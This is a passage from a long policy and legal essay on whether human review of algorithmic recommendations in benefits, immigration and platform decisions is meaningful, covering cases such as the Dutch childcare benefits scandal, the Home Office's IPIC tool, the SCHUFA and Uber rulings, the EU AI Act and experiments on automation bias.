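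Removing one source of opacity may leave the others in place. If the tax office published its model's code, the secrecy would end, but the applicant would still not understand the decision. Poland's profiling program had the opposite problem, because its points system was simple but secret.

### One missing explanation, several failed safeguards

A caseworker who knows the grounds for a recommendation can test them. If the software flagged an application because the mother claims more hours of childcare than she works, the caseworker can look at the employment contract and find that the mother also commutes for two hours a day. The caseworker then has a reason to clear the application and can write that reason down.

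If she has only the 0.9, she doesn't know where to look. She can investigate the whole application from the beginning, which takes much longer, or assume something must be wrong with it. If she assumes so, she has no reasons of her own to record. The mother receives a letter telling her she doesn't meet the conditions, and can't tell which fact to dispute. If she appeals anyway, the judge has either no grounds to examine or a standard paragraph that nobody applied to her case.

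The damage multiplies along the way. Suppose the software wrongly recommends refusing 100 applicants. With invented but plausible figures for each stage, the two situations might compare like this:

| | Caseworkers see the grounds | Caseworkers see only a score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong refusals that caseworkers correct | 50 | 10 |
| Wrongly refused applicants who appeal | 20 of the remaining 50 | 18 of the remaining 90 |
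| Applicants who win | 16 | 6 |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 34 | 84 |

On paper, the office has the same safeguards in both columns: a caseworker, a right of appeal and a judge. But all three need the grounds for the decision, so they all fail when the grounds are hidden. An auditor who counts successful appeals could also draw the wrong conclusion, because she will find 16 in the office that works fairly well and 6 in the one that doesn't.

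This assumes that judges accept inadequate reasons. If judges overturn every decision that lacks proper reasons, missing reasons help applicants, but only those who appeal.

Complaints can also fail completely to reveal errors. One example is Helios, a border watch-list system, though it doesn't recommend decisions. The British Home Office introduced it in October 2024 without a dedicated way for staff to report inaccurate records. As a result, border officers wrongly stopped some people for additional checks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Home Office Reprimanded After GDPR Failure at the Border* reports that none of them complained. According to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), this may be because the Home Office never told them the real cause. A temporary reporting channel opened a year after the launch. By March 2026, officers had used it to raise more than 6,500 incidents, and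 the Home Office had removed around 5,000 incorrect records, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*.

### A Dutch risk score without reasons

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a score of this kind, and it probably made the civil servants in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's study so cautious. The tax authority paid the benefit in advance and reclaimed it from parents who turned out not to qualify. From 2013 it used a risk classification model to choose applications for closer checks. The model, which Amnesty International described in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), learned from past applications, gave each new one a score between 0 and 1, and treated a foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the authority gave them no information about why those applications had scored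 highly.

An official in this position couldn't judge whether a family's high score was justified. She also didn't know to object to the use of nationality, because the tax authority had her review the case without showing her that nationality had raised the score, which was the fact that most needed human attention.

The authority stopped payments to many families under investigation and demanded more evidence from them. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no useful answer, and some who requested their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

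Manual review could have appeared to confirm the model's flags whether or not they were justified. An official who doesn't know why the model flagged an application has to ask for all the paperwork, and few parents can produce every contract and receipt for a year of childcare. She will often find a gap, which makes the prediction look correct, although she might have found a similar gap in many applications with low scores. This is an inference from how the process worked, and it is unclear how often officials cleared the families that the model had flagged.

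The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The data protection authority had concluded that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

Opacity was only part of the cause. Many of the families came under suspicion because investigators had targeted their childminding agencies, not because of a score. Until 2019, the tax authority and the highest administrative court also read the law as requiring parents to repay the whole benefit even for small failings, so a judge who knew why the model had flagged a family might still have ordered the same repayment. But parents who couldn't learn what the authority held against them had little chance of showing that it was mistaken.

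### The Home Office's IPIC tool

The Home Office has an immigration tool that should be much easier to explain than the Dutch model, but the department keeps many of its details secret. The tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), applies written "business rules" to immigration records and recommends the next action for officials to consider.

In *Automating the hostile environment*, the campaign group Privacy International describes what it learned from the tool's training manuals. Officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International asks what would stop officials with backlogs and targets from rubber-stamping when rejecting is so much more work.

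The rule about explanations also limits what others can check later. If officials accept 95 of 100 recommendations, they write five explanations in IPIC, all about actions they decided against, and none about the 95 people who may now face enforcement. A judge or auditor relying on these entries could examine the officials' reasoning only in the cases where it had spared someone. Officials may record reasons elsewhere later, but only after accepting the recommendation.

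The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) records how the Home Office defended the tool in a dispute over the release of the manuals. The Home Office said that IPIC isn't trained on data, does no profiling and only makes recommendations. It also said that staff have no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, and that it encourages them to reject unsuitable ones. Accepting a recommendation has no effect until someone also enters the action in the main casework system. According to the Home Office, the tool recommends which case staff should work on next, not whether to grant an application or bail.

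This reply is partly persuasive, because the extra step gives an official a second chance to think, and deciding which file to open first is less serious than deciding to remove someone from the country. But the Home Office also told the ICO that accepting a recommendation means "the immigration action is appropriate", which is a judgment about the person as well as the order of cases. Privacy International adds that the training materials mention recommendations on deportations, bail conditions and the immigration status of EU citizens. The ICO did not agree that the training guide showed wider use than the Home Office had admitted.

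IPIC follows rules and doesn't learn from data. This addresses a worry about complexity, but it also makes the secrecy harder to excuse, because somebody wrote each rule and could presumably state it in a sentence.

Getting the manuals took almost a year. The Home Office received the request on 18 October 2023 and refused to release any training materials. Its internal review came late and upheld the refusal. The ICO then had to issue a formal notice to get a response, and on 1 October 2024 the Home Office released redacted manuals. It defended the redactions by arguing that people could use more detail to have their cases treated as low priority. The ICO accepted this argument in November 2024 and allowed the remaining redactions.

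The concern about gaming has some force for the tool's rules. If a missing document lowered a case's priority, some people might deliberately discard their documents. But it is a poor reason to hide how officials use the tool. Migrants can't game the tool by knowing that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, or how often officials reject one.

The ICO was ruling on disclosure and did not decide whether the officials' review was adequate. The Home Office's own checks don't settle that either. The department says it examines random samples of data from the tool's features and rules every year, which might reveal a bad rule but not an official who accepts every recommendation.

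In August 2025, Privacy International raised the question of human review in its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, which asked the ICO to stop the use of IPIC and a second tool. The second tool helps officials decide whether people on immigration bail must keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* claims that reviewers can only accept or reject this tool's recommendation, and that an automatic "harm score" sets the minimum time a person must wear the tag. If that is right, a reviewer who thinks the period is too long has no recommendation to reject, because the score sets the period automatically. The Home Office used the second tool in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms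 used in immigration enforcement*.

Computer Weekly reported in August 2025 that the ICO was investigating the complaint. The ICO does not appear to have published an outcome since, so the claims of unlawful processing remain allegations. According to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, a recent report from the campaign organisation Open Rights Group still lists IPIC among the Home Office's tools.

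The Home Office can't make the same defence for its newer software. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* describes a tool that uses GPT-4o to summarise asylum interviews, which the Home Office fully introduced in April 2026. According to Open Rights Group, the Home Office removed 9% of the summaries in the pilot because they were so flawed. The group also warns that the supplier may replace the model without the Home Office knowing how its behaviour has changed. The Home Office says decision-makers cannot use the tool by itself to make a decision, according to EIN, an immigration law news service. The summaries contain no verdict, but when one leaves something out, neither the caseworker nor the department can fully trace why.

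### Canada's disappearing notes

Canada's experience shows how opacity can arise from ordinary software. In 2018, its immigration department began using Chinook, a tool built on Microsoft Excel, to process applications for visas, study permits and work permits. Chinook copies information from the department's main case system into a spreadsheet, so an officer can go through many applications row by row. It also offers standard wording for refusals. The department says Chinook contains no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions.

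Many lawyers first learned how it worked from an affidavit that the government filed in the Federal Court case *Ocran*. The department didn't keep the spreadsheets, so an officer's working notes disappeared unless someone transferred them to the main system, where the applicant and the court could find them.

Suppose two officers refuse the same student with the same standard sentence, which expresses doubt that she would leave Canada after her studies. One officer studied her bank statements and family ties before choosing the sentence, while the other chose the sentence first. Their working notes might have shown the difference, but the surviving records are identical.

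In *Haghshenas*, a 2023 work permit case, an applicant argued that the Chinook software had made the refusal unfair. The Federal Court disagreed because a visa officer had made the decision. The court said it had to judge whether the decision was fair and reasonable on the record, whether or not the officer had help from AI. It added that judging the decision by the software used would put process ahead of substance.

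The court's position makes sense if the written reasons show how the officer reached the decision. Using a spreadsheet doesn't make a reasonable decision unreasonable. But if an officer can add a suitable paragraph to any refusal, the paragraph is no longer evidence that anyone thought the case through. The court also accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, although the department says that Chinook contains no AI, so the court apparently ruled on the tool without an agreed account of what it is.

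Canadian courts are less tolerant of standard reasons that ignore the evidence. In *Patel*, a 2020 study-permit case that was not decided on the use of Chinook, the Federal Court accepted that busy visa offices can give short reasons but required those reasons to respond to what the applicant submitted. This requirement protects an applicant whose strongest document goes unmentioned, but it is less help to someone refused because of a general doubt, since a stock sentence can fit almost any file.

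### Human officials are opaque too

In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Madalina Busuioc divides accountability into three stages. An authority must report what it did, justify it to someone who can ask questions, and face consequences if the justification fails. She argues that opaque algorithms weaken every stage. The agency may not have the information, especially if a company owns the software. Officials can't justify an output they don't understand. And if nobody can diagnose what went wrong, the people affected will struggle to have it put right. She therefore argues for using interpretable models when the stakes are high.

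Katherine Strandburg is more concerned with how an agency sets its criteria. In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019), she points out that in large decision systems some people set the goals, others turn them into criteria, and others apply the criteria to cases. These groups depend on each other's explanations. The Nevada referee who finds the gap in the guidance on missed shifts can tell the people who wrote it. If a model has learned its criteria from data, the referee may never find out which criterion she is applying, so she can't report a bad one. Strandburg also argues that an agency can still explain a lot about an inscrutable model, such as what it predicts, which data it uses and why the agency chose it.

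*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, 2018) argues that human officials are opaque too. An official may not know why she distrusted one applicant and believed another, and if the reason was prejudice, she is unlikely to write it down. An investigator can give an algorithm the same application twice, changing only the applicant's nationality, and compare the results. An official given the same test will remember the first application or guess the test's purpose.

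That is correct, but the test requires access to the model and its data, so it can help an auditor examine a complex model but can't help an applicant when the model is secret. Dutch investigators with access could have changed the nationality on an application and seen the score change, while the parents could not even find out what had made them suspects.

The reply also sets too high a standard for a statement of reasons. A referee's ruling has to give grounds that justify the result, not describe what went on in her head. The claimant can dispute those grounds, and the referee should apply them to the next similar case. She can give them even if she doesn't fully know her own motives. An official who signs because of an unexplained score hasn't found such grounds, and the software's opacity is added to her own. Anyone who wants to understand the decision has to find out what produced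 the score, what influenced the official, and whether she considered the case at all.

Caputo draws a more hopeful conclusion from the comparison. He argues that expert agencies have become hard for courts and the public to understand, and that AI could help outsiders search long records and find the assumptions behind a decision. He proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions, and that courts defer to agencies that have audited their tools properly. These measures would have helped with the Dutch model. They would help less with IPIC's explanation rule unless the audit also covered the officials, because reviewers can accept every recommendation even when the software is sound.

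### What public registers reveal

Several governments now publish lists of the algorithms they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers in 2020, and Caputo notes that American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". Britain has the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which Privacy International recommends as a template for tools like IPIC.

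The British template requires an agency to describe how the tool fits into the decision, what information it gives officials, what people decide or review, what training they receive and how someone can appeal. These requirements are good, but the agency can meet them by describing the official procedure. The template has no field for the override rate, the time officials spend on each case or the results of independent second decisions. The Home Office, for example, could write that a caseworker considers every IPIC recommendation and may reject it. Readers would not learn from that which caseworkers have to explain their decisions, a detail that became public only because campaigners obtained the manuals.

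Registers can also leave out the tools people most need to know about. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen warned in *Dutch Comfort* (2021) that municipal registers could create an impression of accountability while leaving out more contentious uses of AI. According to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions refuses to meet its obligation to publish details of its algorithms, although one of them scored around a million people in a year.

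Even an entry with little detail has some value, because people can't ask about a tool whose name they don't know. The 2023 request for IPIC's manuals cited a 2021 assessment, which the Home Office had released only because of an earlier request about its triage tools. A public entry would have made that earlier request unnecessary.

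## What does the law require of the person who signs?

When an agency writes in a public register that a caseworker considers every recommendation, it is also taking a legal position, because the European Union has different rules for software that decides alone and software that advises a person.

### How a signature changes the rules

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents, or a law permits it and includes safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can give their side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

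Suppose two benefits offices use the same tool. One sends out refusals automatically, so it needs a law that permits this. The other has a caseworker click "approve" first. If her click counts as human involvement, the second office avoids Article 22 by adding a few seconds of work per case.

Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, last revised in 2018, try to prevent rubber-stamping by setting a standard of *meaningful human involvement*. The involvement must be more than a token gesture, and it must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. That person should consider all the relevant data.

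German administrative law allows an official decision to be fully automated only if legislation permits it and the official has no discretion. If staff routinely rubber-stamp an AI's recommendations on discretionary decisions, their office has in effect fully automated those decisions, which the law forbids.

### When a score is already the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided the leading case on scores, *OQ v Land Hessen* (usually called the SCHUFA case), in 2023. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret and argued that its customers made the decisions.

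The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on the German court's account that a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges worried that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score and the lender couldn't explain it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people whether or not they know about it.

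The ruling makes it harder to avoid the rules by having a person formally make the final decision, but the court didn't define "strongly". If the test is how often the decision follows the score, it will cover careful reviewers as well as careless ones. Ana, who corrected all three errors in 100 cases, still agreed with her system 97% of the time. The case also involved two organisations, and a court might reach a different result for an agency that uses its own tool.

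The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) goes further and recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were operating on its own when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. The EDPS says it is not offering a legal interpretation, so this is good advice rather than a rule.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result could be enough, but giving her a formula would not, because she couldn't understand it.

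That last suggestion is sensible, but such explanations are easy to get wrong. In Kuhl and Bush's study, people were told that a better education score would have changed a simulated AI's choice, when the choice was based on gender. The words "actually applied" rule out such an explanation, but only if someone with access to the system checks it.

### Two employees in Kraków

The best-known ruling on rubber-stamping concerns Uber. The company used software with dozens of rules to detect fraud by drivers, and permanently closed the accounts of four drivers it accused of cheating. Uber said that its risk team had investigated each case and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account.

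In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court concluded from Uber's description of the procedure that there had been meaningful human intervention, according to the Dutch law firm De Clercq. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber hadn't shown how its employees influenced the decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or numbers of cases in which the Kraków team spoke to a blocked driver before making the final decision. The court found that the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act," as translated by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers.

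The two courts considered the same procedure, but the first accepted a description of it, while the second wanted evidence that it had affected anything. The second approach is clearly better, because almost any organisation can describe a careful review.

The fourth driver lost this part of the case because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which the court found made human intervention sufficiently plausible. An interview is weaker evidence than the court seems to have thought. Poland's clerks interviewed every unemployed person, yet the early statistics show that they changed under 1% of profiles. Nevada's referees hold a hearing in every appeal, so they would probably pass this test even if they signed each draft without reading it.

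The ruling also affected what the drivers could find out. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the Uber rulings and a related one about the ride company Ola, Metikoš (2023) points out that the court gave the GDPR's right to an explanation only to people who face solely automated decisions. Those people can learn which factors counted and roughly how much, and the companies couldn't withhold everything as a trade secret. Someone gets no such explanation if a person decided their case, even with crucial help from an algorithm. Metikoš prefers the broader reading that the Austrian data protection authority adopted in 2020. Under the narrow reading, when a token reviewer passes as a real one, the claimant loses both the protection of Article 22 and the information that might have exposed the review as a sham.

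Uber didn't fully comply with the orders to provide information, and in October 2023 a court imposed a penalty of €584,000, according to Eurofound (2023), an EU agency that studies working conditions.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine, of €824,990,000, on Uber. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) puts this at almost 2% of the company's 2025 turnover. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and closed some accounts permanently when ratings stayed low. Uber has appealed. It says it never automated permanent deactivations, according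 to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026).

The fine is not a ruling on symbolic review. The French regulator, which worked on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). A company that read only about the fine might decide to hire two people to click "approve". The 2023 judgment is the reason that this shouldn't work, and Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* reports that the Dutch authority also said that human review must be able to change the outcome. (The Amsterdam appeal court ruled on Uber again in January 2026, but Eurofound (2026) shows that this case was about whether drivers are employees.)

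### The EU AI Act

Under the GDPR, the main question is whether a person was really involved in the decision. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, assumes that a person will be involved in "high-risk" uses and sets conditions for that person's work. High-risk uses include deciding who qualifies for public benefits, screening job applicants and assessing asylum claims.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies mainly to the company that builds the system. The company must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, understand its limits, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. The system must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and migration.

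Awareness is a weak remedy for automation bias. Recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment read a warning that one AI could lead them to discriminate, but they followed its recommendations as often as those of the fair AI. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* also criticises the Act for making the builder responsible for raising awareness, since much of the bias comes from how the customer organises the work.

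Article 26 requires that customer, which the Act calls the *deployer*, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act doesn't mention time, so a benefits office could appoint a well-trained official with full authority and then give her 400 files a day. She might argue that "support" includes enough time to read them, but no court has decided this yet.

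Overseers can also have authority in name only. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, England's exam regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm worked.

Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the main elements of the decision itself. It applies when a person made the decision using a high-risk system's output, so it fills part of the gap that Metikoš identified. The Commission's original proposal, which he discussed, contained no such right. The right to an explanation of the decision itself is especially useful against rubber-stamping, because an official who has to state the main elements of her decision can't simply report what the software recommended.

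None of this helps claimants yet, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They were due to start in August 2026, but will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 depends on the same category of high-risk systems, so it probably won't help much before then either. The Act as adopted also gave public authorities until August 2030 to deal with systems they already had. A system that only prepares a decision without materially influencing it can fall outside the high-risk category, unless it profiles people. This gives agencies a reason to describe their software as preparatory, much as SCHUFA did.

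An article in The Parliament Magazine, published before the EU adopted the Act, objected that the Act assumes oversight is effective instead of requiring anyone to demonstrate it. The article cited an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard bad advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. It called for randomised trials for each high-risk use and a ban on systems with biases that reviewers couldn't correct. The final Act requires no such trials. In the opinion piece *AI’s human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) also complains that nobody has explained how companies should comply with the oversight requirement or how regulators will enforce it.

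### Britain makes automation easier

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but changed its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new Articles 22A to 22D define a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was based on profiling. Ministers can make regulations that specify what counts as meaningful involvement.

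Organisations now have more freedom to automate significant decisions, but they must tell people about the decision, let them respond, and offer human review and a way to contest the result. Stricter rules remain for sensitive information such as health data, which a disability benefits office or child-protection team can hardly avoid using.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has long advised that reviewers must weigh the recommendation, consider other relevant factors and have real influence on the result. In its guidance on AI, the ICO warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output. The ICO is right not to treat frequent agreement alone as a problem.

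The ICO then spoke to 30 employers about recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Chambers and Partners, it found that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, and so lacked the necessary safeguards. Many of their impact assessments, which the law requires for risky uses of personal data, also lacked enough detail. These employers had volunteered information to a regulator, so practice at other employers could easily be worse.

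Chambers and Partners concludes that employers must either admit that they automate decisions and add the required safeguards, or give a person a genuine role in each case. The British reform makes the first option more attractive because it lets organisations automate decisions openly in more cases. In the EU, an organisation that can't use one of the exceptions has a strong incentive to pretend that a person decides. However, more people in Britain will now receive a decision that no human has considered. They will get a human review only if they know to ask for one, and benefit claimants in a crisis are unlikely to ask.

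The ICO also has to answer the same question about the state, because Privacy International's complaint about the immigration tool IPIC is partly about human review.

### The United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. The main document for federal agencies is M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. As Caputo notes, it directs agencies to speed up their use of AI. It also sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The required practices include testing, operator training, human oversight and, where appropriate, timely human review and appeal for people affected.

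A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid that classification by adding a nominal reviewer. In this respect the memorandum is better designed than Article 22. But it is an instruction to agencies, officials can waive its requirements, and claimants can't readily sue under it. Caputo also describes how the government has been cutting its expert staff as it adopts AI, including the people best able to review the AI.

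An older federal law, passed in 1988, is more specific than "meaningful involvement" about what the official must find out. It applies when a computer match between databases suggests that someone isn't entitled to a federally funded benefit she receives. With narrow exceptions, the agency can't cut the benefit until it has independently verified the information, told her and given her a chance to dispute it. Verification means investigating specific facts, such as how much money is in an account and whether she can use it. The law covers only certain kinds of matching.

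State rules vary widely. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score calculated by a secret method at sentencing, but required them to explain which other factors independently supported the sentence. Judges must therefore give other reasons, but they could still look for those reasons after reading the score. California has one of the most detailed definitions of human involvement. A reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The definition is part of a privacy law for businesses, so it doesn't bind the state's own agencies.

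### Does the duty protect claimants or agencies?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that they do harm. He says that people judge algorithmic advice too poorly to do what the policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt flawed or controversial tools. When someone objects that a fraud model is inaccurate, the agency can reply that an official checks every flag. If the official then misses an error, the agency and its supplier can blame her.

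Green would require the agency, before using an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed kind of oversight works. The public would also have a say.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the shifting of blame in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. The operator, who had been looking at her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

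Her inattention was a real failing, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber had given her a job in which inattention was predictable. A benefits agency does something similar when it sets a target of 100 approvals a day and then disciplines a caseworker for approving the wrong one.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often add a person to an automated system without deciding what that person's job is. It might be to correct errors, justify the decision, treat the claimant with dignity, take responsibility, or just slow things down. These jobs have different requirements. Correcting errors takes time and independent information, while a person who is there to treat claimants with dignity has to meet them. *Humans in the Loop* also warns that a badly designed combination of people and software can have the weaknesses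 of both, as when "human slowness roadblocks algorithmic speed," a phrase the EDPS quotes.

Nevada's referee probably has all of these jobs. A referee who signs a draft without reading it does none of them except giving the agency someone to hold responsible.

### The case for keeping it

Most of Green's evidence concerns whether people catch errors. That isn't the only reason to want a person to decide.

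Reuben Binns, in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), defends human involvement on the grounds of *individual justice*, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits. A model generalises from earlier cases, and a rule about missed shifts may be right for most workers. The warehouse worker is still entitled to have someone consider her supervisor's text message. Adding text messages to the model's data would help her, but the next claimant will have some other circumstance that nobody included in the data.

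People generalise too, and do so inconsistently. Binns accepts that individual judgment can conflict with treating similar people alike. An appeal can correct some of the inconsistency, but it doesn't remove the conflict.

The duty also makes decisions easier to contest. If the law dropped it, agencies would have less reason to employ anyone who could tell a claimant the reasons for a decision or change it. A court can also question an official, send the case back to her and require her to answer an argument she ignored, which it can't usefully do with a model. Hennis (2026), a consultant, writes in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that a contract can make a supplier responsible for testing and records, but the organisation that makes the decision remains responsible for the review.

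These are good reasons to have an official consider the case, but they don't support a rule that the official can satisfy just by signing, so much of Green's criticism still holds. If failing the duty has no consequences, it mainly helps the agency. The duty is worth keeping where failure does have consequences, as it did for Uber in 2023, when the court treated the decisions as automated.

### Proving that a review was a formality

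Courts rarely see direct evidence that a review was a formality, and most indirect evidence has an innocent explanation:

| Evidence | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reviewer signed within seconds and never opened the file | She didn't assess this case | She already knew the facts, for example from a hearing |
| She approved 100 drafts in a row from a tool that is wrong in 10% of cases | She almost certainly missed errors | She looked, but the file didn't reveal them |
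| She overturned right and wrong recommendations equally often | Her review didn't separate good advice from bad | The errors were invisible to her |
| Her reasons repeat the draft word for word | Little by itself | She checked the draft and agreed with it |
| The software or her manager wouldn't let her change the result | She had no authority | She could refer the case to someone who did |

The second row is strong evidence of missed errors because, if the tool's errors are independent, a run of 100 correct drafts would occur only about once in 38,000 attempts. If the tool were wrong in 3% of cases, such a run would occur about 5% of the time, and the same record would be much weaker evidence. Hennis, like Wagner, wants reviewers to depart from recommendations often enough to show that they can, but that test would count Ben's three bad overrides in his favor.

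Combined evidence is more convincing. If the logs show that a caseworker approved 100 drafts from the 10% tool at 20 seconds each, opened no exhibits, and had a manager who questioned every override, it is hard to think of an innocent explanation. She might still have considered a particular claimant's case, but a court could reasonably expect the agency to show that she did.

The claimant will almost never have these records. The AI Act will require deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but logs of what the software did may not show what the reviewer read. Much therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. The Amsterdam appeal court ruled against Uber because Uber couldn't show that its reviewers had made a difference. If the drivers had needed to prove that the two employees in Kraków never really looked, they would probably have lost.

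## Which changes to the work make review effective?

An agency that may have to prove in court that its reviewers make a difference needs to organise their work so that they do. A change to the work can help reviewers catch more errors, but it can also make them reject more correct advice, may affect what they learn, and usually takes time. All of these effects matter, because reviewers could catch every error by rejecting every recommendation.

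Researchers have run experiments on when, how often and in what form advice appears. Most ideas about workloads, managers and audits are still proposals.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

The simplest change is to have reviewers record a provisional judgement before they see the recommendation. The Nevada referee would enter "quit" or "dismissed" before opening the draft.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this order on professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, with help from an AI tool their company was considering. Eleven saw the tool's results together with the X-ray. The other eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis, which they could then change.

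When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag immediately agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who decided first. But deciding first made them less likely to follow good advice as well as bad. This shows up in the findings on which experts usually agree, where the right answer is most certain:

| Share of diagnoses that were right | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
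| Advice shown immediately | 96% | 62% |
| Provisional diagnosis first | 94% | 66% |

With so few radiologists, these small differences could be due to chance. If they are real, deciding first raises accuracy by four percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by two when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was wrong about 6% of all findings.

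The radiologists who decided first hardly used the advice. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional diagnoses, although the AI had disagreed with about 20 times that many. They called the AI useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so the extra step did not obviously slow the work, perhaps because the radiologists spent so little time on the advice.

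An agency might want provisional judgements even if they don't improve decisions, because they show what its staff would have decided alone. The agency can't learn this from approvals.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared answering before seeing the advice with two other forms of *cognitive forcing*, which means making people think before they accept advice. The researchers showed 199 members of the public pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its advice immediately, with an explanation. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing it.

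When the AI was wrong, 64% of people with ordinary explanations chose its ingredient, compared with 48% of those with cognitive forcing. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, still well below the 49% among people with no AI. Over all questions, though, the two groups did about equally well (56% with ordinary explanations and 57% with cognitive forcing), so those with cognitive forcing must have made less use of right advice. The averages imply that they were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for the others.

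The experiment found no clear difference between the three kinds of forcing. A 30-second wait would be much easier to introduce than a provisional judgement, and would add 15 minutes a day for someone who reviews 30 cases. But a caseworker who knows the draft is coming might spend the wait answering email instead of thinking about the case.

Cognitive forcing also helped some people more than others. Participants had to choose which ingredient to remove and what to replace it with. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the rest it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups gained about equally on the easier question of which ingredient to remove.

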